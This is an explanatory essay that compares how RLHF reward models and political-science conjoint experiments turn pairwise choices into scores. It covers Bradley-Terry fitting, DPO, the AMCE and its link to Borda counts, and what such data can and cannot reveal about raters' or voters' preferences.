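# What pairwise comparison data can and cannot reveal about the values of human raters

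## How comparisons between two answers become a score

A pairwise comparison records which of two options a person chose. Developers of AI language models collect thousands of these comparisons by asking raters to read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a function that gives every answer a single number, to the raters' choices, and train the language model to produce answers with high numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Survey researchers have used pairwise comparisons for much longer. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two hypothetical candidates, immigrants or policies, and the researcher infers which features influenced their choices.

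Researchers in both fields describe their results as people's preferences, and sometimes as people's values. How well the data support these descriptions depends on how researchers turn choices into scores.

### One recorded choice

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to do about a landlord who wants to raise the rent by 20%. Answer A is four sentences long and suggests checking the lease and calling a tenants' association. Answer B is a page long, explains notice periods and includes a draft letter to the landlord. A rater reads both and chooses B. This adds one row to the dataset, containing the prompt, the two answers and a record of the rater's choice.

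The row doesn't record why the rater preferred B. The rater may have liked the letter, taken length for care, or spotted a legal mistake in A. The row also doesn't record how strong the preference was, so a rater who found B marginally better and one who found A useless leave the same mark. If the two answers seemed equally good and the form had no button for a tie, the mark is close to a coin toss. The row often includes nothing about the rater, who is usually not the person with the rent problem. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, that what a user meant can differ from what a labeler took the user to mean.

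Some datasets record more than which answer an annotator preferred. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset on how AI agents should handle private information, annotators could call one answer clearly better, slightly better or tied with the other, and they wrote down their reasons. But one of the reward models trained on it learns from the average vote, on a scale from −2 to +2. If two annotators clearly prefer opposite answers, their average is zero, the same as if both had called it a tie. Outsiders can seldom check how developers gathered such data. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

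### The Bradley-Terry score

To get from marks to numbers, a developer needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

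The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ, of the score gap. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, raters choose it 73% of the time; a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses A.

Fitting runs the formula backwards, from choices to scores. For each comparison the developer computes the logistic loss,

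loss = −log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

which is small when the fitted scores made the actual choice likely and large when they made it unlikely. If B scores 1 point above A and the rater chose B, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose A, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores until the total over all comparisons is as low as it will go. Suppose that 100 raters compare A and B and that 73 choose B. The total is then lowest with B about 1 point ahead. It would also be lowest there if a single rater, asked 100 times, chose B on 73 of those occasions, so a wavering individual and a divided crowd yield the same score.

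Few pairs get anything like 100 raters. What makes the method workable is that the scores are not free-standing numbers, one per answer. They are outputs of a neural network that reads the prompt and the answer, so whatever it learns from one pair carries over to answers that nobody has compared. Ouyang and colleagues took a language model, removed its last layer and trained it to put out one number instead. They also saved their labelers' time by asking for rankings: each labeler put between four and nine answers in order, and every ranking became between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. (A ranking cannot place A above B, B above C and C above A, so comparisons derived in this way can never reveal that a labeler's preferences run in a circle.)

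The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Scores of 3 and 2 therefore predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 102, and the developer can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted probability. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, which they did by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero. Scores for different prompts also can't be compared. If an answer to a tax question scores 5 and an answer to a request for a poem scores 2, this doesn't show that raters liked the tax answer better, because no rater compared the two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device."

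### From the score to a trained language model

In the next step the developer treats the language model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt, and changes it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. There is a brake on this. The reward model saw comparisons between answers of a certain kind and may be badly wrong about answers of other kinds, so the developer also penalises the policy π for moving away from the model it started as, π₀. The quantity to maximise is

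average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two distributions differ, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). With β at 1, a lead of 1 point multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by 2.7. With β at 0.1, the same lead multiplies them by about 22,000. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that errors which look minor in the scores can become large ones in the finished model. At this stage, then, the size of a gap matters a great deal, although each comparison recorded only a direction.

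A shortcut leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the best policy and solved it for the score:

r(answer) = β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so the last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The remaining expression contains only probabilities that the language model supplies. The developer can put this expression into the logistic loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. The score is still implicit in how far the model has raised or lowered each answer's probability, and it still depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption. What holds for a reward model's scores therefore largely holds for these implicit scores too.

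Developers in 2026 use both routes. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two open models, lists RLHF among the training stages of the larger one, while *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes direct preference optimisation. Often no human supplies the labels. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, describes combining pairs judged by an AI model with pairs in which a stronger model's answer is simply counted as preferred to a weaker model's. Such data may train a good model, but they can't reveal raters' values because no human rater made the choices. The question about values arises for human choices, such as the public votes between chatbots used, along with other data, in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026).

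### Conjoint analysis and the AMCE

Conjoint analysis began as a problem in measurement theory. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey asked when an ordering of combinations, such as jobs that differ in pay and hours, is enough on its own to assign numbers to their components. They showed that if the ordering meets certain consistency conditions, one can give each level of pay and each level of hours a number so that adding each job's two numbers reproduces the ordering. Market researchers took up the idea in the early 1970s to find out what buyers wanted from a product.

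In the same decade, the economist Daniel McFadden developed a theory of how people choose between options. In his random utility model, each option's utility is the sum of a systematic part, which depends on its attributes, and a random part, and the person picks the option with the higher total. If the random parts follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the chance of choosing one of two options is the logistic function of the difference between their systematic parts, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Halpern and colleagues therefore present the standard reward model as a random utility model, closely related to the models economists use to forecast demand for things like train tickets.

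Political scientists adopted the method later. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto objected that an estimate based on a model of how people decide is valid only if people do decide that way. They proposed relying on randomisation instead. In one of their experiments, 311 Americans each saw six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates. Each candidate's description, called a profile, listed eight attributes, including religion, profession, income, age and military service, and a computer chose the value of each at random. Respondents had to pick one candidate from each pair, a format called forced choice. They also rated each candidate from one to seven.

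Those eight attributes allow 186,624 different profiles, and the experiment showed fewer than 4,000. Nobody could estimate the appeal of every profile from that. Hainmueller and colleagues therefore defined a summary, the average marginal component effect or AMCE. For an attribute with two values of interest, t₁ and t₀, it is

AMCE = E[Y(t₁, rest) − Y(t₀, rest)]

Here Y is 1 if the respondent chooses the profile and 0 if not. "Rest" is the profile's other attributes and the entire opposing profile, and E is an average over respondents and the random draws of the rest. The AMCE is the average change in a profile's chance of being chosen when one attribute changes and everything else stays the same.

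For income, the AMCE is based on the probability that respondents choose a rich candidate over a particular opponent, minus the probability that they choose a poor but otherwise identical candidate over the same opponent. This difference is averaged over all combinations of other attributes and opponents, with more weight on combinations that the design produces more often. No respondent can make all these comparisons, but none has to, because random draws give rich and poor profiles the same other attributes and opponents on average. Under full randomisation, the AMCE is therefore the observed share of rich profiles that respondents chose minus the observed share of poor profiles that they chose, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) sets out. This also requires that earlier tasks do not influence later ones and that the order of the two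 profiles does not matter.

For example, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked each of 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between two proposals for regulating AI, nine times. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Aiming at safety rather than innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 12 percentage points, roughly four times the effect of either other attribute. People also chose the first proposal 56% of the time. This violates the condition about order, but safety proposals appeared first and second equally often, so the preference for the first proposal does not bias the comparison between safety and innovation.

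Since one proposal in each pair had to win, the 12-point difference means that respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. But in about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so neither aim could gain an advantage. This implies that when the aims differed, the safety proposal won about 60% of the time. Both percentages for safety are correct, but the 56% includes pairs with the same aim and the 60% excludes them.

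### Where the two traditions differ

| | Comparisons for AI training | Conjoint experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Option | A whole answer, usually written by a language model | A profile, described by a short list of attributes |
| Chooser | Paid contractors, users of a chatbot, or an AI model | Survey respondents, often recruited to resemble a population |
| Randomisation | Chance may decide which answers the model produces, but nobody assigns their features | A computer draws the value of each attribute |
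| Fitted quantity | A score for every answer, including answers nobody has compared | The AMCE, an average effect of one attribute on choices |

The row on randomisation matters most. In the rent example, answer B was longer than A, covered more law and came with a letter. One model wrote all of this together, and the rater judged the answer as a whole. A conjoint researcher would have randomised the length and the letter separately, so that some long answers had no letter and some short ones did. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* uses an extreme case, in which each pair sets a large model's reasoning beside that of a much smaller one, and the two may differ in almost every respect. A reward model fitted to answers whose features vary together can predict choices between similar answers very well and still reward the wrong feature.

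The two fitted quantities also serve different purposes. A developer needs to score answers that the language model has not yet written, which requires some assumption that carries over from old answers to new ones. Hainmueller and colleagues could avoid assuming how people choose because they estimated only an average over profiles they had designed themselves.

### Three claims a reader may want to make

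Comparison data can be used to predict what people will choose. If six of ten raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the ten are typical of their group, another rater from that group will choose A about 60% of the time. Such predictions are the easiest claims to check, because researchers can hold back some choices and see whether the model predicts them. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted 72% of the choices of labelers whose data they had learned from and 70% of those of other labelers. Two labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so there was little left to predict. The predictions still concern only the people who did the choosing. The same paper describes its models as aligned to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly labelers and researchers at OpenAI, and not to broader human values.

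A claim about what most people prefer is different because it depends on how many people prefer each answer. With ten raters and one pair, the count is simple, and A has a majority. A majority is harder to establish when each pair gets one or two raters and the model combines thousands of pairs into one scale. It is also harder when the result is an average marginal component effect (AMCE), because political scientists disagree about whether to read an AMCE as a statement about majorities.

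Pairwise choices also don't record how much raters care. The six who chose A may have seen hardly any difference between the answers, while the four who chose B found A insulting. Or the six may have cared a great deal and the four not at all. A developer who wants to do well by all ten would treat these two cases differently, but the dataset contains six votes for A and four for B in both.

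## Deciding what the comparisons are meant to measure

A vote count shows which of two answers more raters chose. Researchers usually want to know something more general, such as whether people prefer shorter answers, stricter regulation or female candidates, but the options they compare differ in several ways at once. "People prefer women" might then mean that women get more votes, that women win more often, or that more people would choose the woman if two candidates were otherwise identical. One of these statements can be true and another false for the same set of choices.

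Political scientists have argued since 2019 about which of them an AMCE supports. The dispute affects a large body of published work. In October 2026 Molitor and colleagues still described the AMCE as one of the estimands (the quantities a study sets out to estimate) that conjoint researchers target most often.

### Five voters and four candidates

Political scientists often read an AMCE as a statement about what the majority wants. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that it can point the opposite way from the majority, even if every respondent has a consistent ranking and follows it. Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, used their example to introduce the dispute at a meeting of political methodologists. It has five voters, who rank four candidates:

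| Rank | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Male Republican | Female Democrat |
| 2nd | Female Republican | Female Republican |
| 3rd | Male Democrat | Male Democrat |
| 4th | Female Democrat | Male Republican |

Voters 1 to 3 care most about electing a Republican, and they choose the man when both candidates are from the same party. Voters 4 and 5 care most about electing a woman, and they choose the Democrat when both candidates are the same gender. If a man runs against a woman from his own party, he wins by three votes to two, whether they are Republicans or Democrats. The majority therefore prefers men when everything else is equal.

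To get the AMCE, we have every candidate run against every other. Each candidate faces three opponents, with five voters voting in each contest, so a candidate can win at most 15 votes.

| Candidate | Votes from voters 1 to 3 | Votes from voters 4 and 5 | Total out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male Republican | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Female Republican | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Male Democrat | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Female Democrat | 0 | 6 | 6 |

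The two men win 14 of a possible 30 votes, and the two women win 16. The AMCE of being a man is therefore 14/30 − 16/30, which is −1/15, or about −7 percentage points. A conjoint experiment with these five people would show that being a man makes a candidate less likely to be chosen.

The reversal happens because some voters give gender more weight, relative to party, than others do. Replacing a woman with a man of the same party moves the candidate up one place for voters 1 to 3 and down two places for voters 4 and 5. Across the five voters, men gain three places and lose four, a net loss of one. Dividing that loss by 15 (five voters times three opponents) gives the 1/15. If gender had moved candidates by the same number of places for every voter, the sign would have matched the larger group's preference.

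Both sides of the dispute call this difference "intensity", by which they mean only the number of rivals a candidate overtakes when one attribute changes. That number depends on which other attributes the researcher included. It doesn't measure how much a voter minds the result, so Voter 4 may hardly care who wins.

The example contains a second conflict. The male Republican beats each of the other three by three votes to two, but the female Republican has the higher total, because all five voters prefer her to the male Democrat. (A developer who fits a reward model to votes like these runs into the same conflict.)

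### Why the AMCE is a difference in Borda scores

Adding up a candidate's wins in this way is called the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. Dividing the total by the most votes the candidate could have won gives the Borda score, which is the chance that a random voter prefers this candidate to a random opponent. The female Republican's Borda score is 10/15, or 67%.

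Abramson and colleagues proved that the AMCE is always a difference between such scores if every profile is equally likely to appear. The idea of the proof is short. Take one voter with a fixed ranking of Q profiles. This voter chooses a given profile over a random opponent with a probability equal to the number of profiles ranked below it, divided by Q − 1. That is the profile's Borda score for this voter. The AMCE takes the average of these probabilities over all male profiles, subtracts the average over all female profiles, and then averages the result over voters. All of these steps are averages and subtractions, so their order makes no difference, and one can equally well work out each profile's score across the whole electorate first:

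AMCE of men over women = average Borda score of male profiles − average Borda score of female profiles

(If a profile can also meet an identical copy of itself, Q takes the place of Q − 1 and the five voters give −1/20 instead of −1/15. The sign stays the same.)

In *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues extended the proof to experiments in which some profiles appear more often than others. Each opponent that a profile beats then counts in proportion to how often the design produces that opponent. The extension requires the two profiles in a pair to be independent but allows the attributes within a profile to be correlated.

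Abramson and colleagues offer a method for using an AMCE to put limits on the share of respondents who prefer a feature. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment on AI regulation, which found a 12-point advantage for safety over innovation, can illustrate the logic. Its three two-valued attributes allow eight possible proposals, each of which can be paired with seven others. Suppose that every respondent has a fixed ranking of the eight and favours the same aim whatever the other attributes are. A respondent who cares about the aim first ranks all four proposals with the favoured aim on top, which produces an individual effect of 4/7, or 57 points. A respondent who uses the aim only to choose between otherwise identical proposals produces an effect of 1/7, or 14 points.

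If 37% of respondents favour safety strongly and 63% favour innovation weakly, the AMCE is 12 points in favour of safety. It is also 12 points if 97% favour safety weakly and 3% favour innovation strongly. Nothing suggests that opinion on AI regulation actually divides in either way. Because respondents' answers are partly random, the true limits on the share favouring safety are wider than 37% and 97%. Lundgren and Tallberg write that differences of this kind "indicate the direction and magnitude of preferences". They do so for the average respondent, but they don't show how many respondents are on each side.

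### The case for measuring vote share

Bansak and colleagues, three of whom had proposed the AMCE, accept all of this. They warn that a positive AMCE for older candidates doesn't show that most voters prefer older candidates, and that an AMCE of 5 points doesn't show that older candidates would win elections 5 points more often. They reply that the AMCE measures an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote, which election researchers also want to know.

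The five voters illustrate this too. Against a random opponent, the male Republican can expect 60% of the votes and the female Republican 67%. The male Democrat can expect 33% and the female Democrat 40%. In this electorate, either party gains about 7 points on average by replacing its man with a woman. The result holds however voters decide, and under both proportional and majority electoral systems, but it requires respondents who resemble the electorate and profiles that resemble the candidates.

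Bansak and colleagues also argue that a measure of voting should take account of intensity, because real candidates almost never differ in only one respect, and a voter's choice depends on which differences matter most to them. Suppose that each voter would choose the candidate who shares their handedness if the two were otherwise identical. Because most voters are right-handed, an enormous majority would prefer the right-handed candidate in such a pair, perhaps a larger majority than favors any policy. Yet handedness would make no difference to any election, since voters would decide on the candidates' policies and experience. The AMCE of right-handedness would be close to zero, which is the correct answer for someone who wants to know what wins votes. The preference of voters 1 to 3 for men is a little like this, since it affects their choice only when both candidates belong to the same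 party.

They add a comparison with medicine. A drug that saves a few lives and gives many more people a brief side effect can improve health on average, even though most patients would have felt better without it. Medical researchers still report the average effect. The AMCE is the same kind of average, so an objection to it on these grounds would apply to most randomised experiments.

The comparison with medical research works well for votes, because an election adds them up. It's less convincing if the aim is to describe what people value. A medical researcher has some reason to think that a life outweighs a headache, whereas a conjoint researcher can only count how many rivals a profile overtakes, and that count would change with a different list of attributes.

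To find out what election researchers want to know, Bansak and colleagues reviewed articles on voting published in four journals between 2015 and 2019. Of the 82 that studied how candidates' or parties' characteristics affect vote choice, 87% had a main outcome of vote share or its individual equivalent, whether a person votes for the candidate. The review left out conjoint experiments because Bansak and colleagues wanted to know which quantities researchers choose when they aren't already using the AMCE.

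Articles that use conjoint experiments, by contrast, mostly ask about preferences. Ganter's *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* (2021) distinguishes between describing what respondents prefer and explaining how an attribute affects who gets selected, for instance in an election. Among 61 articles with forced-choice conjoint experiments in six journals, Ganter found 52 that asked about preferences, nine mixed cases and none that asked purely about selection. Yet 59 of the 61 reported AMCEs or close relatives of them. Both reviews were done by parties to the dispute, who classified the studies themselves, but the findings don't contradict each other. Election researchers mostly measure votes, while researchers who run conjoint experiments mostly write about preferences, many of them on subjects such as immigration or taxes where nobody is standing for election.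 The conjoint researchers then report a quantity whose best defence is that it predicts vote shares.

Imai concluded that the claims of both sides are true. They agree on what the AMCE is but disagree about which quantity is more useful, which he says "must be judged for a given application". People who collect comparisons between chatbot answers must make the same judgement. A company that wants its answers to beat a typical rival's as often as possible needs something like a vote share, and it should pay attention to a feature that decides the choice for even a small group of raters. But if the company announces that most of its raters prefer brief answers, it is making a claim about how many raters prefer them, and a higher average chance of being chosen isn't enough to establish that.

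### Counting elections, people and direct contests

Researchers who want something other than the expected vote share have several alternatives, and most of them demand more of the data. Two of them sound almost the same:

probability of winning = share of contests in which more than half of the voters choose the man

fraction preferring men = share of voters who choose the man in more than half of the contests

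Three of the five voters prefer men, and men win three of the four contests between a man and a woman. The male Democrat loses to the female Republican by five votes to none, but this counts the same as a defeat by three votes to two. That is why both figures favour men while the AMCE favours women.

Both definitions contain a cutoff at one half, which makes them hard to estimate. Random errors tend to cancel in an average, but not when the researcher first has to sort contests or people into two groups. Suppose that every voter would choose the woman in 60% of contests between a man and a woman, so 100% of voters prefer women. A researcher who sees three such contests per voter, and goes by which gender the voter chose more often, will put 35% of the voters in the wrong group and report that only 65% prefer women.

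For the probability of winning, researchers can at least pool the answers of all respondents, but that still leaves few answers per contest. Candidates with eight two-valued attributes can meet in more than 16,000 different contests between a man and a woman. If 1,000 respondents each judge 20 pairs, they give 20,000 answers, about one per contest at best. Researchers therefore need a model to predict the vote share in any contest from the attributes of both candidates. In the procedure that Bansak and colleagues sketch, researchers fit such a model, count each contest as won or lost according to whether the predicted share is above one half, and then average the wins over all the contests of interest. Based on simulations, they consider this feasible if the researcher tests the model's predictions carefully.

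Bansak and colleagues were much more pessimistic about estimating the fraction of voters who prefer an attribute. The researcher has to classify each respondent separately, and a typical conjoint experiment collects only a handful of relevant choices from each. The researcher also needs a rule for classifying someone who might prefer the woman among Republicans and the man among Democrats. Bansak and colleagues suggest going by which gender has the better average rank, but they recommend a different kind of study, such as a survey that asks people directly about the attribute. Some people will give the respectable answer to a direct question. Schwarz and Coppock, in *What Have We Learned about Gender from Candidate Choice Experiments?*, think that conjoint experiments largely avoid this problem, because they show so many attributes that nobody can easily tell which one decided a respondent's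 choice.

Ganter's own proposal, the average component preference, is closer to the AMCE. It uses only contests between profiles that differ in the attribute of interest. For a given value of that attribute, the researcher takes the probability that a profile with that value beats a profile with each rival value, averages these probabilities, and subtracts one half. In the four contests between a man and a woman, the five voters give the men 9 of 20 votes, or 45%. The average component preference is therefore −5 percentage points for men and +5 for women.

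The average component preference adds little to the AMCE when an attribute has only two values, but it is useful when there are three or more. For example, respondents might choose between immigrants who are doctors, teachers or cleaners, with each occupation appearing a third of the time. They might split evenly between doctors and teachers, but choose doctors over cleaners 90% of the time and teachers over cleaners 60% of the time. The AMCE of being a doctor instead of a teacher is then 10 points, although respondents show no preference between the two in direct contests. The whole effect comes from the contests against cleaners, and it would shrink if cleaners were rarer. Ganter calls this a compositional effect and objects to reading it as a preference. The average component preference starts instead from the direct contests, where the figure for doctors against teachers is zero. But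 it still averages over voters, so a minority for whom gender comes first can outweigh a majority for whom it comes last. In the five-voter example it has the same sign as the AMCE, so it would be the same mistake to read it as a majority preference.

### An estimate of how many people prefer women

Zhirkov, Neuner and Scholten, in *Marginal Component Effects as Measures of Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, note that the debate has considered only averages, although many of its questions call for data on individuals. Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026), in *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, try to get from averages to individual preferences. In an earlier reply to critics of the average marginal component effect (AMCE), Hainmueller and coauthors had concluded that typical conjoint data can't reveal the fraction of people who prefer an attribute. The new method estimates that fraction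 by making additional assumptions about how people choose.

It rests on the same logistic function σ as a reward model. The chance that a respondent chooses profile 1 over profile 2 is

P(respondent chooses profile 1) = σ(β · (x₁ − x₂))

Here x₁ and x₂ are numerical descriptions of the two profiles' attributes, and β contains the respondent's weight for each attribute value. A negative weight on "male" means the respondent is less likely to choose a male candidate. An ordinary logit model gives all respondents the same weights. Acharya and colleagues instead train a neural network to estimate the weights for people with given characteristics recorded in the survey, such as party, age and education. To keep the network from memorising answers, they divide the respondents into ten groups and estimate the weights for respondents in each group with a network trained on the other nine. A further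 correction gives valid confidence intervals for the average weights.

They applied the method to a candidate experiment by Saha and Weeks, in which 1,191 respondents each judged three pairs of candidates who differed in policy agenda, talent, number of children, gender and whether they had run before. The average weight on being a man was −0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.01. Between two otherwise identical candidates, that weight gives the man a 47% chance of being chosen, so gender made almost no difference on average. But the weight was negative for 83% of respondents, so by this estimate a large majority would prefer the woman if all else were equal.

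Acharya and colleagues reconcile the two figures much as the handedness example would. Gender accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how much respondents liked the candidates, while the policy agenda accounted for 66%. If they are right, most people lean towards women, but gender hardly ever decides their vote. Being empathetic also had an average weight near zero (−0.02), but respondents divided almost evenly on it, with 49% in favour and 51% against. Somebody who looked only at the averages couldn't tell a weak consensus from an even split. Acharya and colleagues attribute the split over empathy to party, but the size of the party gap is unclear because they report an average weight of −0.28 for Republicans in one passage, and −0.01 for Republican women and −0.08 for Republican men in another.

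The distinction also changes the reading of a well-known result about democracy. Graham and Svolik showed 1,605 Americans pairs of candidates, some of whom had done things like prosecuting journalists or closing polling stations, and concluded that only 11.7% of Americans put democratic principles first when they vote. Acharya and colleagues estimate from the same choices that each of seven undemocratic actions had support from fewer than 5% of respondents. Both findings can be true, because a person may dislike the prosecution of journalists but dislike the other party more. Acharya and colleagues estimate that 40% of liberals and 88% of conservatives would accept such prosecution in exchange for a candidate from their own party. The share of people who object to an undemocratic action is therefore very different from the share who would change their vote over it, and a headline about how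 much Americans value democracy could be based on either.

### How far to trust the 83%

The estimate that 83% prefer female candidates depends on two assumptions that the AMCE does not require. One is additive utility, meaning that a respondent's liking for a candidate is the sum of separate weights for each attribute. This assumption doesn't fit voters who value assertiveness in men but dislike it in women, unless the researcher adds a term for that combination. It also doesn't fit voters who reject any candidate with a scandal, regardless of the candidate's other attributes.

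The other assumption concerns whose weights these are. The network has only the 15 recorded traits to work with, so it estimates the average weight of people who share a respondent's traits. Suppose that among 40-year-old Democratic women with degrees, 60% prefer female candidates and 40% prefer male ones, equally strongly. The model would give all of them the same weight and count every one as preferring women. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are averages and understate how much people differ. A cruder model that ignored respondents' traits would give everybody the average weight of −0.11 and count 100% as preferring women. The 83% figure therefore depends heavily on how much variation the network detects, and it has no confidence interval because nobody has yet worked out the formal statistics for such fractions.

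Some evidence supports the method. Its average effects agree closely with ordinary AMCEs, although this checks only the averages. In simulations it accurately recovered the fractions of people on each side of an attribute, but the simulated people had additive preferences that depended only on recorded traits, so the simulations tested neither assumption. An experiment on tax plans provides a better check, because its respondents had separately stated their ideal tax rates. Among the 401 who gave ideal rates for both the lowest and the highest incomes, the gap between those rates correlated at 0.43 with the gap that the model inferred from their choices. The model clearly captured some real differences between individuals but missed many others. That experiment supplied 16,000 choices, compared with 3,573 for the one on gender. Under the guidance of Acharya and colleagues, 3,573 choices are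 just about enough to estimate fractions across a population but too few to estimate individuals' preferences accurately.

Other experiments on gender can't settle the matter, because they mostly report averages. Schwarz and Coppock gathered 67 experiments from six continents in which researchers randomised a candidate's gender. Being a woman raised support by about 2 percentage points on average, and the effect was positive in three-quarters of the experiments, though we can't infer from this what proportion of voters favoured women. The effect was larger among female respondents than male ones, and in the United States it was slightly negative among Republicans.

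An average effect of 2 points is consistent with either a large majority that leans slightly towards women or a small minority that strongly prefers them. If men and women appear equally often, a voter who always takes the woman over the man chooses a given woman 75% of the time and a given man 25% of the time. That is an effect of 50 points, which Ganter shows is the maximum for a two-valued attribute in such a design. If 4% of voters behaved like this, they would produce the 2-point average by themselves, even if the other 96% all preferred men but used gender only to break ties between otherwise identical candidates. Schwarz and Coppock cite Abramson and colleagues' argument and decline to interpret their own result as a majority preference. Random assignment alone is enough for the 67 experiments to show that being a woman did not, on average, reduce support for hypothetical candidates.

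### Matching the question to the estimand

The five-voter example gives every voter's complete ranking, so we can calculate each of these quantities exactly. In a real experiment, researchers have to estimate them, and the last column lists what each estimate requires.

| Question | Estimand | Answer for the five voters | What an estimate needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does being a man change a candidate's expected vote share? | AMCE | It lowers it by about 7 points | Random assignment of attributes |
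| What share of the vote does a man get against a woman? | One half plus the average component preference | 45% | Random assignment, and pairs that differ in gender |
| How often does a man beat a woman in a majority vote? | Probability of winning | In 3 contests out of 4 | A model that predicts the vote share in every contest |
| How many voters prefer a man, other things being equal? | Fraction preferring an attribute | 3 out of 5 | Many choices from each voter, a direct question, or a model of individual preferences |
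| How many voters would accept a candidate of the gender they like less to get the party they prefer? | Fraction for whom one attribute outweighs another | 3 out of 5 | Weights for both attributes for the same voter, which usually means a model such as that of Acharya and colleagues |

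## Working out what a reward model learns when raters disagree

A conjoint researcher can choose which of these quantities to estimate, but a developer who fits a reward model seldom does, because minimising the logistic loss already determines what the scores will track. When all raters apply the same standard, the scores estimate how well each answer meets it. When raters want different things, the model still gives each answer a single score, so fitting it means weighing some raters' preferences against others'. Under ideal conditions, the scores then rank answers by Borda score, the quantity that also underlies the AMCE.

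### One standard or many preferences

Suppose raters compare two answers to the tenant whose landlord wants to raise the rent, and one answer gives the wrong notice period. The law sets the notice period, so raters who choose that answer have missed a mistake. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual view of reward modelling, in which any rater could stand in for any other and conflicting choices are noisy observations of one underlying truth. More comparisons then bring the scores closer to that truth.

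Now suppose both answers are correct, but one is blunt and the other warm. If 60 raters out of 100 choose the blunt one, the other 40 haven't made a mistake. More raters would show more precisely how the population divides, but no number of raters would show which tone is correct. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that maximum likelihood, the statistical method behind the logistic loss, suits people who are all trying to estimate the same thing. They propose that when people's values differ, a reward model should be judged by the standards that theorists apply to voting rules.

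Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or a lapse of attention. They prove that, despite hidden context, the fitted scores rank answers by average utility if each answer's utility varies around its average in the same way and independently of the other answers. Lapses of attention may come close to meeting this condition, but a taste for warmth doesn't, because a rater who has it will favour all the warm answers.

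The choices themselves can sometimes reveal that one scale doesn't fit every rater. Suppose half the raters value answers A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, the other half are indifferent between them, and every rater follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Then 69% of choices favour A over B, and 69% favour B over C. A single Bradley-Terry model that matched both figures would predict 83% for A over C, but the true figure is 74%. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that, in general, one Bradley-Terry model can't represent a mixture of several. To use this as a test, a developer would need many raters for each pair. Even then, a poor fit might mean only that individual raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

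### Why the scores follow the Borda order

With unlimited comparisons among a fixed set of answers to one prompt, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the answers by their Borda scores, whatever the raters' preferences are. This holds when the pairs are chosen at random and each answer can take any score, with no neural network linking the scores.

The proof is short. Write P(A ≻ B) for the share of raters who prefer A to B. If the developer raises A's score slightly, the loss from comparing A with B changes at the rate

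σ(r(A) − r(B)) − P(A ≻ B)

which is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the minimum, these changes must cancel out across all of A's opponents, so that

average over B of σ(r(A) − r(B)) = average over B of P(A ≻ B)

The right-hand side is A's Borda score, so the fitted model reproduces every answer's overall win rate exactly, even if its predictions for individual pairs are all wrong.

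For the last step, define f(t) as the average over B of σ(t − r(B)). This is the win rate that the model predicts for an answer with score t. The function is the same for every answer, and it always rises with t. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score, and the reverse. (For f to be the same function throughout, each answer's opponents must include the answer itself, which counts as a tie.)

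A best fit doesn't always exist. If all raters prefer one answer to every other, the loss keeps falling as that answer's score rises. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty for large scores, which guarantees a minimum and leaves the Borda order unchanged.

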